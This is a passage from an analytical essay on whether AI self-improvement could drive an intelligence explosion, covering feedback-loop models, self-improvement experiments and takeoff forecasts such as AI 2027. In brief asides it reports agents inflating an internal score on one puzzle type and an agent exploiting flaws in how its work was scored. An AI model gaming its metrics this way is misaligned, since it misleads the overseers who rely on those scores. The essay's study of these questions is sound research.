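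In a note for METR (2026), Cunningham and Whitfill call their calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They are least certain about the link from capability to algorithmic progress, and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Their caution seems right. The data suggest that the loop was too weak to sustain itself up to early 2026, but most of the evidence comes from one company's survey of its own staff.

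### When revenue pays for the next improvement

The calibration covers only improvements in algorithms, but a company can also sell a better model and spend the revenue on chips, data and staff to build the next one. Cunningham and colleagues add such economic loops to the research loop in a larger version of their model. The combined feedback can then pass the threshold even if better algorithms alone would not. In principle, a loop in which revenue from better models pays for larger training runs could sustain itself even if AI contributed nothing to research.

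The calibration leaves out the economic loops because they work more slowly and would require estimates of five more elasticities. There is little evidence on these loops. AI companies' revenue has grown around threefold a year, but investors provide most of the money the companies spend, so budgets depend on expectations as well as revenue. In a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten said that AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. An estimate based on algorithms alone therefore understates the total feedback by an unknown amount, though the economic loops can't produce an explosion faster than companies can build data centres.

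### Recursive criticality

Burtsev (2026), in *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, arrives at a very similar condition by a different route. He borrows the idea of a reproduction number, which in epidemiology is the average number of people each infected person goes on to infect. His version is:

R_AI = χ × a ÷ σ

Here *a* is the increase in research productivity that a small gain in AI capability could bring, χ (chi) is the fraction of that increase that carries through development to the next system, and σ (sigma) is the rate at which further progress gets harder. A small improvement leads to larger ones in later development cycles if R_AI is above 1, but its effect fades if R_AI is below 1.

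In the simple Jones model, R_AI equals the returns to research multiplied by the extra research effort from a 1 per cent gain in efficiency. It is therefore 1.5 in the accelerating case in the table and 0.7 in the other. Burtsev notes that R_AI is closely related to the condition that Cunningham and colleagues derived independently. This agreement makes the mathematics more credible, but it adds no evidence about whether R_AI is above or below 1 in reality. Burtsev presents his numerical scenarios as demonstrations, not forecasts, and says that existing tests don't identify how better AI affects the productivity of later AI development.

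His model is more useful for interpreting the evidence. In it, extra staff and chips speed up progress without changing R_AI, so rapid progress doesn't show that the loop sustains itself. Steady progress is also compatible with a self-sustaining loop, because one with R_AI just above 1 would at first look like ordinary improvement.

Separating χ from *a* also helps, because an AI system can produce a lot of research that never reaches its successor. Reviewers may not have time to check the results, or the improvements may fail in a full training run. Lambert predicts in Interconnects AI that adding compute and agents will bring more "loss and repetition", which amounts to a low χ. A company could raise χ by reviewing AI work more efficiently, even with people still closely involved, so autonomy is a poor guide to the strength of the loop.

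Burtsev also shows how self-amplification can end. In one version of the model, progress gets harder as AI approaches the limit of what a research paradigm can achieve. If capability runs from 0 today to 1 at that limit, σ is 2 ÷ (1 − capability), so it starts at 2, reaches 4 halfway and rises to 10 at 0.8. If χ × *a* stays at 5, R_AI starts at 2.5, drops to 1.25 halfway and falls below 1 once capability passes 0.6. A new paradigm could move the limit and restart self-amplification.

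Several companies could also sustain a loop together that none of them could sustain alone. Suppose each of two laboratories has a reproduction number of 0.6 for its own improvements and gains another 0.5 from every improvement at the other, through published papers, shared software or staff who change jobs. If both improve by the same amount, each then gains 1.1 times that amount, which puts the combined loop above 1. The estimate of 9 per cent at Anthropic could therefore be correct and still understate the feedback across the industry. How far it falls short depends on how often laboratories learn things from each other that they would not have found anyway.

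### Naam's case that the loop is far too weak

The futurist Ramez Naam is more pessimistic about the loop than Cunningham and colleagues. In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (2026), he concludes from their model and current data that the loop would have to be roughly 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself. He still expects very rapid progress by the standards of other technologies, and he acknowledges that he could be wrong, since forecasters have often underestimated AI.

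Part of Naam's evidence comes from OpenAI. In a follow-up, *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, he reports that the company used 124 times as many tokens (the pieces of text that a model reads and writes) per researcher but ran only 1.6 times as many experiments. Its models also needed human help on much shorter research tasks than their benchmark scores had suggested. He adds that training and thinking time both face steep diminishing returns, and that Anthropic says more powerful AI has been key to maintaining its current pace. If so, some of AI's contribution offsets the growing difficulty of research rather than accelerating progress.

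Naam's range is plausible given the data. It overlaps with the lower rows of the table of uplifts, and the spending-based method gives the same range if companies spend 10 per cent of their research budgets on running AI researchers. But nobody outside the companies knows the real share, and judging by OpenAI's figures, it appears to have been growing very quickly. If the share were 30 per cent, the shortfall would be only about 2 to 3 times. Noah Smith, who published the essay on his blog, called the case cogent but said that it necessarily rested on many assumptions.

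The comparison between tokens and experiments is also weaker than it looks. The number of experiments depends on the supply of chips as well as on the researchers, so it might have risen by only 1.6 times however good the agents were. Agents could also raise productivity without raising the count, by helping researchers choose better experiments. The rise in token use mostly reflects the company using more AI, whereas the condition depends on what happens when the AI gets better.

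Naam also argues that there is no sign yet of a runaway acceleration. In Burtsev's model, however, a loop could pass the threshold before anyone noticed a change in the trend, which is a reason to be careful with this argument. According to Hyperdimensional's *Iron Makes Iron*, METR has since estimated that Anthropic's models are improving on well-specified tasks at around twice their earlier rate, though a faster pace doesn't show that the loop sustains itself.

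### Whether more AI researchers means more discoveries

In the follow-up, Naam questions the value of λ, the exponent for parallel work. In Eth and Davidson's illustrative model, twice as many researchers produce twice as many papers, so λ is 1. Naam reports that a 2026 paper by Alan Chan and colleagues assumes that doubling research labour makes software improve about 2.6 times as fast. That is a λ of about 1.4, which would mean that researchers become more productive as their number grows.

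Naam thinks the experiments on large teams of agents point the other way. More agents solve many problems faster, he says, but their ability to solve harder problems grows logarithmically at best. With logarithmic returns, each tenfold increase in the number of agents brings only the same gain. Progress cannot then accelerate if every doubling of efficiency takes a fixed percentage more research than the last, because the research needed grows exponentially while the research done by a workforce that doubles each time grows only in equal steps.

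A post on the blog of Princeton University's Center for Information Technology Policy makes a similar point about Good's argument. If intelligence grows at a rate proportional to its own logarithm, more intelligent machines always improve themselves faster, but growth is barely faster than linear. The post calls it very plausible that designing machines has diminishing returns like those in chess, but says nobody can know for sure.

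Naam's evidence would be decisive if AI progress depended on solving a few very hard problems, but it is less relevant if progress comes from many moderate improvements, which different agents can look for at the same time. Naam accepts that the amount of independent work done can grow in proportion to the number of agents. He expects self-improvement to need conceptual breakthroughs, whereas Anthropic believes that most progress comes from scaling systems up and fixing what breaks. Giving larger and larger groups of agents a hard problem can't settle this disagreement. A better test would measure how many useful improvements to a real training process groups of different sizes find with the same experimental compute.

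Even if Naam is right about today's agents, the strength of the feedback loop could change abruptly as AI takes over the remaining human work. By Amdahl's law, raising AI's share of the work from 80 to 95 per cent can triple the speed-up. If a gain of a few ECI points gave AI research judgment, it could therefore speed up research far more than the previous 16 points did. However, experiments would still take time and chips, which limits how much any gain in labour can speed up research.

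## How fast and how far a self-sustaining loop would run

Suppose the loop passes the threshold, so that each doubling of efficiency comes faster than the last. With returns to research of 1.5, each doubling takes about 79 per cent as long as the one before. If the first takes a year, infinitely many doublings fit into less than five years. In reality this pattern has to break at some point, and the case for an intelligence explosion depends on how far AI improves before it does.

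### Growth that outruns every exponential

In many models of self-improvement, any growth faster than exponential reaches infinity at a definite date. The philosopher Toby Ord argues in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that this result comes from the type of equation modellers usually choose:

Rate of change of A = k × A^r

Here A is capability and k is a constant. If r is 1, growth is exponential. If r is even slightly above 1, A becomes infinite in a finite time. Some equations lie between these two cases. For example, if the rate of change is A × log A, the logarithm of A grows exponentially. If A starts at 2 and its logarithm doubles every year, A is 4 after one year, 16 after two, 256 after three and 65,536 after four. This growth eventually overtakes every exponential, but A is finite at every date.

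Ord tells the two kinds of growth apart by adding up the time that each small gain takes. If capability A grows at the rate f(A), the time needed to reach infinity is the integral of 1/f(A) from the starting capability upwards. This time is finite for A^1.001 and infinite for A × log A. Few equations produce growth that is faster than exponential but does not reach infinity in finite time, so such growth would be little more than a curiosity if every improvement fed back into research instantly.

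### Generation time

Improvements feed back with a delay, because a company has to design, train and test a new system before that system can do any research. Ord calls the time for one full pass round the loop the "generation time", and Burtsev builds a similar delay into his model. The table shows when successive generations would be finished if the first took four months.

| Generations completed | Every generation takes 4 months | The nth generation takes 4/n months | Each takes half as long as the last |
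|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Month 4 | Month 4 | Month 4 |
| 2 | Month 8 | Month 6 | Month 6 |
| 3 | Month 12 | Month 7.3 | Month 7 |
| 10 | Month 40 | Month 11.7 | Just before month 8 |
| 100 | Month 400 | Month 20.7 | Just before month 8 |
| Infinitely many | Never | Never | Month 8 |

If each generation takes four months, there are three generations a year, however large each gain is. If every generation squared the capability of the last, a system that started at 2 would reach 256 after one year and about 18 quintillion after two. Capability would grow extremely fast, but it would not become infinite in a finite time, because there would be only finitely many generations, each with a finite gain.

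If each generation takes half as long as the last, the times are 4, 2, 1, 0.5 months and so on, which add up to eight months. Capability would then become infinite at month eight even if each generation added only the same small amount. Ord proves that capability can rise vertically only if the generation times add up to a finite total and the gains add up to an infinite one. Even enormous gains can't make up for generation times that shrink too slowly, as they do in the middle column.

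This matters less for safety than for mathematics, because ruling out infinity is no reason to expect a manageable pace. The middle column never leads to infinity, but it fits 100 generations into less than two years. If each generation doubled capability, the total gain would be a factor of about 10³⁰.

The result also limits what we can learn from a short stretch of data. Growth of 10 per cent in one month, 20 per cent in the next and 30 per cent in the third is faster than exponential, but it would never reach infinity if the pattern continued. In Ord's more general models, a measurement over a limited range can neither confirm nor rule out a vertical rise, because that depends on the loop's whole future course. He still counts such measurements as limited evidence. An estimate like the 15 per cent threshold can therefore suggest whether progress is accelerating now, but not how long the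 acceleration will last.

### What stops generations from getting shorter

The processes that improve AI have very different generation times. Ord puts them at decades for a successor to today's most advanced chip-making technology, months for better pretraining, and seconds for a better scaffold (the code around a model that manages its prompts, tools and memory). The fastest loops change only a small part of the system. He thinks an agent that keeps redesigning its own scaffold would make some progress and then run out of improvements, unless something also improved the underlying model.

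In 1985 the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff described a loop in which AIs speed up the computers they run on. If they double computer speed in two years, they then run twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and computing speed becomes infinite at the end of year four. But faster thinking would not shorten every step equally, because new chips also need capital and a factory can produce a new generation only so quickly.

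Better algorithms could shorten training runs, but a company could instead use the gain to train a more capable model in the same time, which would not shorten the generation. Testing and deployment also take time. If a four-month generation consists of three months of training and one month of testing and deployment, even instantaneous training would allow only 12 generations a year until someone found a way to test faster.

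Experiments take longer on larger models too. *A-Evolve-Training* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2026) describes an automated system that trains a model with 30 billion weights. The paper roughly estimates that each trial costs a thousand times as much as one on a model the size of GPT-2, where an agent can test an idea in minutes and repeat the test freely.

If generation time does reach a minimum, the shape of growth depends on the gain per generation. If each generation doubles capability, then capability doubles annually at one generation a year and grows 4,096-fold annually at one a month. If a month is the minimum, the growth rate rises steeply as generation time falls from a year to a month, then stays constant. Ord finds a course like this quite plausible, with the fast exponential phase ending in a plateau as AI approaches some limit.

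He adds that even a constant tenfold speed-up could be dangerous. He told Rob Wiblin in July 2026 that self-improvement probably wouldn't cause an intelligence explosion.

### Growth spurts and low ceilings

A loop can also stop early because AI improves only part of the process. In the example of two necessary processes that use equal amounts of compute, perfecting one of them only doubles overall efficiency. Cunningham and colleagues express this as:

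1/A = 1/A₁ + 1/A₂

A is overall efficiency, and A₁ and A₂ are the efficiencies of the two processes. If AI can improve only the second process, each improvement weakens the loop.

| Improvement in the second process | Overall efficiency | Overall gain from a further 1% improvement |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1 | 0.5% |
| 2 times | 1.33 | 0.33% |
| 10 times | 1.82 | 0.09% |
| 100 times | 1.98 | 0.01% |
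| Unlimited | 2 | None |

Google DeepMind (2025) reported that AlphaEvolve, a coding agent that runs on its Gemini models, had made an important kernel in Gemini's training 23 per cent faster. The kernel is a small program that multiplies large matrices on a chip. Gemini had thus helped to speed up its own training, but total training time fell by only 1 per cent. These figures imply that the kernel had taken up roughly 5 per cent of training time, so even an infinitely fast version would have saved no more than that.

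Many small savings can still add up, and AlphaEvolve also cut kernel optimisation from weeks of work to days. A spurt ends only if AI can't move on to whatever has become the bottleneck. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where it is easy to check whether a change works, such as in making finished models run faster, and to help less with designing new architectures. That could be a serious limit, since Gundlach and colleagues traced most of the past gain in efficiency to a new architecture and a better balance between model size and data.

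Some processes also have little room left for improvement. A kernel that already achieves half of its maximum possible efficiency can become at most twice as efficient. Other algorithms have improved by orders of magnitude and may do so again, so a limit on one component is little evidence of a similar limit on the rest.

A fixed supply of training compute could be a more general limit. Cunningham and colleagues give a deliberately extreme example in which capability equals training compute multiplied by either algorithmic quality or training compute, whichever is smaller. With 100 units of compute, raising algorithmic quality from 10 to 100 raises capability from 1,000 to 10,000. Raising it further to a million adds nothing until the company gets more compute. The example shows how automated research could produce many better algorithms but very little extra capability.

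### Experiments that ran the loop for several rounds

Several teams have run small versions of the loop. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) defines two kinds of progress that help in interpreting their results. In the first, a system achieves more and more by building on earlier work but gets no better at making improvements. In the second, a "positive recursive gain", the system helps to create a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, or a larger one with the same work. Rising scores are enough to show the first kind, but acceleration requires the second.

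In *A-Evolve-Training*, AI agents post-trained a 30-billion-weight NVIDIA model to solve logic puzzles for a public competition. They worked for four rounds over several weeks, with no human help after set-up. The agents used an internal test to guide their work, and the competition's leaderboard provided an outside measure.

| Round | Internal score | Leaderboard score |
|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.79 | 0.80 |
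| 1 | 0.82 | 0.82 |
| 2 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.85 |
| 4 | 0.89 | 0.86 |

The final model came eighth out of roughly 4,000 entries, just behind the best human submission at 0.87. On the leaderboard, the gains shrank from two points a round to one. This is weak evidence of diminishing returns, because the scores are rounded and there may have been little left to gain. The internal scores suddenly rose faster in round three, mostly because the agents had found a way to raise the score on one type of puzzle. The system detected that the internal score had become misleading and changed its search policy.

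The experiment could not have shown a recursive gain, because the model that the agents trained never took part in the research. Each round also restarted from the same human-checked code and kept only the search policy and a record of lessons from earlier rounds. Shi and colleagues chose this design after an earlier version failed. In that version, specialised agents built on each other's unfinished work, and uncontrolled variation accumulated along with the intended changes. This is one team's experience, but it shows how a loop can accumulate errors as well as improvements.

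Other training experiments show no consistent pattern in how gains change from round to round. In *Agent-World* (2026), a model trained for two rounds on tasks aimed at its weaknesses. Its score on MCP-Mark, a test of using software tools, rose from 29.5 to 38.1 per cent, but across the benchmarks the second round brought smaller gains than the first. *Self-Evolving Agents through Privileged Retrospective Distillation* (2026) followed two small models for ten rounds. On ScienceWorld, a set of simulated science tasks, their scores fluctuated around the baseline at first and improved noticeably only in later rounds. On SearchQA, a question-answering test, their scores barely moved. The paper attributes the difference to how much useful behaviour the models could still learn from each task.

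The loop in *RSI-Env* (2026) was closer to genuine self-improvement. An agent first rewrote its own scaffold, which raised its accuracy on factual questions from 82 to 85 per cent. The updated agent then trained its own model on 48 examples it had written, which raised accuracy to 88 per cent. Each step added three percentage points, but two steps are too few to show a trend. The paper also reports that using a stronger outside system to make the improvements did not consistently lead to better results. This counts against any argument that assumes a more capable AI is automatically better at improving AI systems.

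Srikanth, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Recursive self-improvement of AI research agents*, tested this last point directly. Their system spent eight days rewriting the code of an AI research agent and keeping the versions that did best on hidden tests. The underlying models stayed the same. The system accepted seven of 99 proposed rewrites, and the agent's score rose from 0.703 to 0.778, passing the 0.749 scored by an agent that people had developed over two years. Two of the seven came within the first six attempts, and the other five took another 79 attempts. Rewriting the code is quick, but each attempt took about two hours on average because the system had to test every version.

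During this run, the human-built agent proposed all the rewrites. Srikanth and colleagues therefore ran an "ignition test", in which an improved agent took over that job. Over three runs of 50 attempts each, it reached an average grade of 0.780, compared with 0.782 for the human-built agent. It got there in about half as many attempts, but they call the result inconclusive because the runs varied so much. More runs would have been too expensive.

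*Hyperagents* (2026) offers the most encouraging evidence of a recursive gain. Its agents learned ways to improve themselves while working on paper reviews and robotics. When they then moved to grading Olympiad mathematics, they improved faster and reached higher scores than agents starting from scratch. The paper treats this as support for the possibility that such gains compound, and one transfer to a new task could not justify a much stronger claim.

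### More labour, broader ability or neither

Even a loop that keeps accelerating might not produce the machines that Good had in mind. In models of algorithmic efficiency, AI researchers become more numerous but no more intelligent, so Ord says they describe a "labour explosion". He regards the models as something of a lower bound, since AI would presumably also work on increasing its intelligence. However, these models can't show how far intelligence would rise.

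Some abilities might also stay weak even with unlimited labour or compute. Ord warns that performance may level off on work that no program can check. Measures of capability can miss such weaknesses. METR's time horizon is the length of task that an AI system completes with a 50% success rate, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. A system with an infinite time horizon would be perfectly reliable at the kinds of task in the test, but it could still be poor at learning from experience or at creative work.

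Cunningham and colleagues' model separates narrow capability, which helps to improve algorithms, from broad capability, which produces value in the wider economy. Only narrow capability has to feed back for the loop to accelerate. AI could therefore keep getting better at optimising code, and perhaps at mathematics and programming in general, while improving slowly at work that is hard to check. They think narrow acceleration is more likely in the near term than broad acceleration.

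The experiments give some support to this view. In *RSI-Env*, gains on the target benchmark sometimes came with losses on others. The agent that Srikanth and colleagues improved transferred its gains better. Some of its largest gains were in weather forecasting, which was not used to select the rewrites, and it also became less likely to exploit flaws in how its work was scored. But the forecasting task consisted of changing code to raise a measurable score, so the result shows transfer to a new subject, not to a different kind of work.

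A narrow loop could become broader. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that a system pursuing better benchmark scores might discover an algorithm that learns from far fewer examples and keeps learning after release. Such an algorithm could improve AI at many kinds of work, including work that nobody can score automatically. A narrow loop's chance of finding one depends partly on research judgment that present agents lack.

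## How takeoff forecasts treat the step, and whether they need it

Several forecasters have put dates on an intelligence explosion. To estimate how long a takeoff would last, the period in which AI goes from roughly human level to far beyond it, they need a number for each link that Good left out. They can measure it, ask researchers to estimate it, or choose a value that seems reasonable. In the best-known forecasts, most of the numbers that matter beyond human level are researchers' estimates or values the forecasters chose.

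### Davidson's compute-centric model

Tom Davidson built an early model of this kind in a 2023 report for Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation. In the model, takeoff starts when AI could readily automate 20 per cent of cognitive tasks, weighted by their economic value in 2020. It ends when AI could automate all of them, which is roughly where most intelligence explosion arguments begin.

In the model, AI improves as the largest training run uses more effective compute, which grows through better algorithms, cheaper chips and bigger budgets. The length of the takeoff depends on how much more effective compute it takes to get from 20 to 100 per cent, and how fast effective compute grows. Davidson chose a factor of 10,000 for the increase needed, but thought anything from a factor of 10 to a factor of 100 million plausible. The link between brain size and IQ suggested a factor of about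 100, but the difference between the language models GPT-2 and GPT-3 suggested about 100,000.

The estimate of takeoff speed rests on more data. Davidson fitted a model to historical research spending and progress in chips and algorithms, though he called his estimate of spending on algorithms shaky. With his best guesses for every input, the takeoff lasts about 12 years if AI does none of the research and about 5 if it takes over tasks as it becomes able to do them. Allowing for uncertainty in the inputs lowered the median to about 3 years. In the model, feedback from AI shortens the takeoff considerably, but growing human investment would complete it anyway.

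Davidson wrote much less about the step from human-level AI to superintelligence, which wasn't his main subject. He guessed that it would take less than a year, mainly because human-level AI would increase research effort on algorithms more than tenfold, and algorithms were already doubling in efficiency about once a year. At ten times that pace, efficiency would double ten times in a year, a gain of about 1,000 times. But in the model itself he cautiously assumed one doubling every 2.5 years, which at ten times the pace would mean only four doublings in a year, a gain of 16 times. Neither figure accounts for ideas getting harder to find, and nobody knows how large a gain superintelligence would require.

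### The AI 2027 forecast

*AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues, 2025) describes the period after human level in far more detail. According to Astral Codex Ten's summary, *Introducing AI 2027*, coding agents in the scenario greatly speed up AI research in 2027, and superintelligence arrives by early 2028. Kokotajlo and colleagues later added a note saying that 2027 had been their single most likely year for human-level AI, and that their medians were somewhat later.

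Kokotajlo and Lifland (2025), in *Takeoff Forecast*, supplied the numbers. They define four milestones:

- **Superhuman coder:** AI that does the coding in AI research as well as a company's best engineer, 30 times faster, and with 30 times as many agents as the company has researchers.
- **Superhuman AI researcher:** the same for all of AI research, including the choice of experiments.
- **Superintelligent AI researcher:** AI whose lead over the best human researcher is twice that researcher's lead over the company's median one, measured in doublings of the value of their work.
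- **Artificial superintelligence:** AI that is much better than the best person at every cognitive task.

The forecast assumes that the first milestone arrives in March 2027 and that training compute then stops growing. For each stage, Kokotajlo and Lifland estimate how long people would need to complete it without AI's help, and by what factor AI speeds up the work at the start and end of the stage. The speed-up rises smoothly in between.

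| Stage | Years for people alone | Speed-up from AI | Calendar time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superhuman coder to superhuman AI researcher | 4 | 5 to 25 times | 0.3 years |
| Superhuman to superintelligent AI researcher | 19 | 25 to 250 times | 0.3 years |
| Superintelligent AI researcher to superintelligence | 95 | 250 to 2,000 times | 0.16 years |

(These are medians. Kokotajlo and Lifland also allow a 15 per cent chance that the first superhuman coder is already a superhuman AI researcher.)

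The forecast fits well over a century of human research into about a year, mainly because the speed-up keeps rising. If the speed-up stayed at 25-fold once AI could do all of the research, the last two stages would take more than four years instead of less than six months.

The figures for people alone are just as uncertain. To get the 19 years, Kokotajlo and Lifland assume it takes 10 years of research to produce an AI as good as a company's median researcher, and another 5 to reach the superhuman AI researcher. The second step therefore multiplies total research by 1.5, from 10 years to 15. The stage after it is twice as large, so it multiplies the total by 1.5 squared, from 15 years to about 34, which adds 19. If the second step takes 10 years instead of 5, the same calculation gives 60 years instead of 19.

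### Where the speed-ups came from

All four speed-ups are estimates, not measurements. Kokotajlo and Lifland chose the figure of 5 by listing ways fast coding would help and guessing a multiplier for each. For example, they guessed that concentrating chips on the most valuable project would speed up research by 1.5 to 3 times, and wasting less compute by a further 1.2 to 2 times. Multiplying their guesses gave 5.8. Extending this method to the superhuman AI researcher gave 417, which they rejected because it felt too high. They acknowledge that this also casts doubt on the 5.

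The figure of 25 rests partly on surveys. Six AI safety researchers estimated how fast they would work with a tenth of their compute, and their median answer was 60 per cent of their present speed. Kokotajlo and Lifland lowered this to 40 per cent for researchers at frontier companies, then extrapolated to a thirtieth of the compute. On that basis, researchers who worked 30 times faster on the same chips would make progress about 7 times faster. Kokotajlo and Lifland multiplied this by 3 for having more researchers and by 2.5 for having only excellent ones, then reduced the result to 26 because copies of one AI would share blind spots.

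The 3 was a guess, and the 2.5 came from a survey of eight friends who worked, or had worked, at OpenAI and Google DeepMind. A separate calculation, which started from interviews with five current or former employees of frontier companies, gave 24. Both calculations use the same 2.5, and both have 90 per cent ranges from below 10 to above 100, so their agreement gives only limited support to either result.

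To get the figure of 250, Kokotajlo and Lifland extrapolated beyond human ability. They surveyed friends, whose median estimate was that research would go 3.25 times faster if everyone at a company had the research judgment of its best researcher instead of its median one. The superintelligent AI researcher is two such steps above the best person, so they multiplied the speed-up by 3.25 squared, or about ten. To get 2,000, they extended the pattern again and then lowered the result by judgment. This is close to a quantified version of Chalmers's proportionality thesis. The survey estimate is about differences between human colleagues, but Kokotajlo and Lifland apply it to AIs more capable than any human, which nobody has observed.

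Scott Alexander, who helped write the scenario, says in Astral Codex Ten's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* that the case for speed-ups on fixed compute comes partly from "armchair attempts to enumerate possibilities" and partly from asking researchers. Kokotajlo and Lifland have added a disclaimer that their forecast relies substantially on intuition, because there isn't enough evidence to extrapolate conclusively. Publishing the guesses still improves on the classic arguments, because a sceptic can change a guess and work out what follows.

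### Criticism of the forecast

Second Thoughts' *When Decades Become Days* questions whether even superintelligent AI could speed up research 2,500 times, and calls for the scenario to give more detail on the activities that make up AI research. This is reasonable, because one slow activity can hold up the rest.

One version of this objection uses Amdahl's law. If carrying out experiments takes half of researchers' time and AI can't speed it up, the law seems to limit the overall speed-up to 2 times. Kokotajlo and Lifland reply that AI could exceed that limit by choosing much more valuable experiments, without carrying out any of them faster. They are right, because the law assumes that the work to be done stays the same. But their reply makes the forecast depend on how much better than people AI can get at choosing experiments.

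They believe there is room for at least a thousandfold improvement over the best people. Their main reason is that ability seems to rise steeply among top researchers, with no sign of levelling off. This is some evidence that ability can go beyond the human range, but it doesn't show how far. They describe their reasoning about the ceiling as highly speculative, and add that the story would be much the same if the speed-up stopped at 1,000 times.

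Forecasters also disagree about how to measure progress. Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett of Epoch AI argue that returns to research are probably near or below 1 once experiments and data count as inputs, so AI research would raise efficiency less than tenfold before slowing down. Kokotajlo and Lifland use returns of about 4. They argue that studies of efficiency leave out new abilities, which older algorithms might never reach with any amount of compute. They compare this to chess, where they say the champion Magnus Carlsen would never match the best programs even after billions of years of study. The studies may well have this gap, but Kokotajlo and Lifland concede that such gains are hard to measure, so their value of 4 remains a judgment.

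In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam compares the forecasts with data from inside AI companies. He looks at the length of research task that OpenAI's systems complete 80 per cent of the time in real work. That length grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than *AI 2027* or extrapolations from METR's benchmark tasks implied. His evidence is a good reason to doubt dates that depend on benchmark trends, although it covers only a few months and includes little or no data from Anthropic. It is weaker evidence about the speed-ups predicted to follow the superhuman coder, because no such system exists yet.

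### Revisions since 2025

Kokotajlo and Lifland have revised their forecasts several times through the AI Futures Project, which Kokotajlo runs. In May 2025, Lifland responded to feedback with changes that noticeably delayed his date for the superhuman coder, according to the project's *Timelines Forecast* (2025). In December, the project's new *AI Futures Model* (2025) put full automation of coding about three to five years later than the old model had. Much of the delay came from lower estimates of how much AI speeds up research before coding is fully automated. Changing assumptions about an early part of the loop can therefore move the forecast by years.

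In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario's predictions for 2025. This grading can show whether AI progress that year kept to the scenario's schedule, but it can't test the predicted speed-ups of 25 times or more, which the scenario places in 2027.

The later forecasts use a milestone called the automated coder, the point at which a leading company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for this milestone from late 2029 to mid-2028. At the time, the model relied on METR's time horizons. In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) admitted that this method had "huge weaknesses", because nobody knows what time horizon an automated coder would have, or whether any finite one would be enough.

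They therefore added two other methods, one based on revenue and one on coding uplift. In the uplift method, which they prefer, they subtract 1 from the uplift, estimate how quickly the remainder doubles and extend the trend. For example, an uplift of 2 times leaves 1, which becomes 8 after three doublings, so the uplift is then 9 times. This brings the forecast closer to something measurable. But estimates of present uplift vary widely, as the gap between Anthropic's and METR's surveys showed, and the forecaster still has to choose the uplift that counts as full automation.

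After METR reported in November 2026 that progress at Anthropic had sped up, Kokotajlo wrote that the intelligence explosion seemed set to happen "in 2027 after all", according to Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026). METR's Ajeya Cotra had said that some evidence naively implied extreme superintelligence within a year, and in the same article she called for far more and better concrete evidence.

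thezvi took the METR report seriously but did not go as far as Kokotajlo. In *Quickly, There's No Time*, he disagreed with the AI Futures Project's latest update and put the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at a little under 50 per cent. He also warned that small changes in the rate of acceleration can shift the date dramatically. The AI Futures Project's own record supports this, since its forecasts moved later by years in 2025 and then earlier again within months.

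### Clark's estimate and the September 2026 paper

In May 2026 Jack Clark estimated a chance of about 60 per cent that an AI would build its own successor unaided by the end of 2028. This is a personal estimate and covers only automation, which would not necessarily speed up progress. Treating it as the probability of an intelligence explosion assumes that the rest of the argument for one holds.

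Clark also contributed to a more cautious paper that September, as did the Turing Award winners Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) think AI is on track to automate most AI research within a few years, and possibly all of it. They say some tentative extrapolations suggest that by mid-2028 AI will be able to carry out research projects lasting months. They conclude from the evidence only that an intelligence explosion is possible.

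Their argument depends on the returns to research. They take central estimates of 1.2 to 1.9 from Ho and Whitfill, who used historical data on three areas of AI. If AI did all the research, returns stayed at this level and nothing else interfered, progress would become ten times faster within about 18 months.

These estimates have a better basis than guesses by a few friends, but the last condition is demanding. If compute accounts for two-thirds of research effort, as Ho and Whitfill estimate for a frontier company, the range falls to about 0.4 to 0.6, and progress would slow. Chan and colleagues argue for the step openly. They discuss compute separately and call the evidence on it mixed. They also say they lack data on which tasks will resist automation, and direct evidence on how much slow processes, such as training runs of three months or more, would hold progress back.

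Press coverage left out some of this caution. Olson (2026) wrote in *AI pioneers warn of an "intelligence explosion"* that, according to the paper, models that can automate their own improvement "will create" an intelligence explosion. The article later says that an explosion is far from certain.

### Acceleration with people still in the loop

All of these forecasts include a period in which AI does part of the research and people do the rest. Davidson's model shows how progress can accelerate during this period. If AI takes over half of the tasks, people can do twice as much of each remaining task, which doubles output. AI can also do far more of its own tasks than people did. Under Davidson's assumption about how much the remaining tasks limit output, this could raise output by a further factor of up to four, for a total gain of 2 to 8 times. If AI does three-quarters of the tasks, the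 total gain is 4 to about 60 times.

The lower figures match Amdahl's law, while the higher ones are based on the assumption that extra AI work can partly make up for scarce human work. In either case, each model that takes over more tasks speeds up research further, even if no model can do all of them. Research keeps accelerating only while AI takes over more tasks or gets better at those it already does. Chan and colleagues cite a 2026 study by Davidson and others, which found that automation could in principle set off an explosion despite such bottlenecks if it advanced fast enough in both software and hardware research.

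### Better chips and more revenue

AI can also help to design better chips, which then train and run better AI. Davidson's historical data suggest that this loop has high returns: each doubling of cumulative spending on hardware research went with about five doublings of computing power per dollar, compared with 1.25 doublings of efficiency for spending on algorithms. But hardware research also needs equipment. Davidson's "wild guess" was that, without more of it, unlimited AI labour would speed up the research by at most about 100 times. Manufacturing adds a further delay. A company can use a better algorithm almost immediately, but new chips have to be made in factories, which Chan and colleagues note take years to build and equip.

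In the economic loop, revenue from better AI buys compute and data for the next system. Cunningham and colleagues combine it with the research loop in a single condition. Algorithmic progress accelerates if the following three quantities add up to more than 1:

1. **Research:** how much better algorithms raise AI capability, multiplied by how much that capability speeds up further research, after allowing for ideas getting harder to find.
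2. **Revenue spent on training:** how much better AI raises revenue, multiplied by how much the extra training compute and data improve AI.
3. **Revenue spent on research:** how much better algorithms raise capability, multiplied by how much that raises revenue and by how much the extra experimental and inference compute speeds up research, again allowing for harder ideas.

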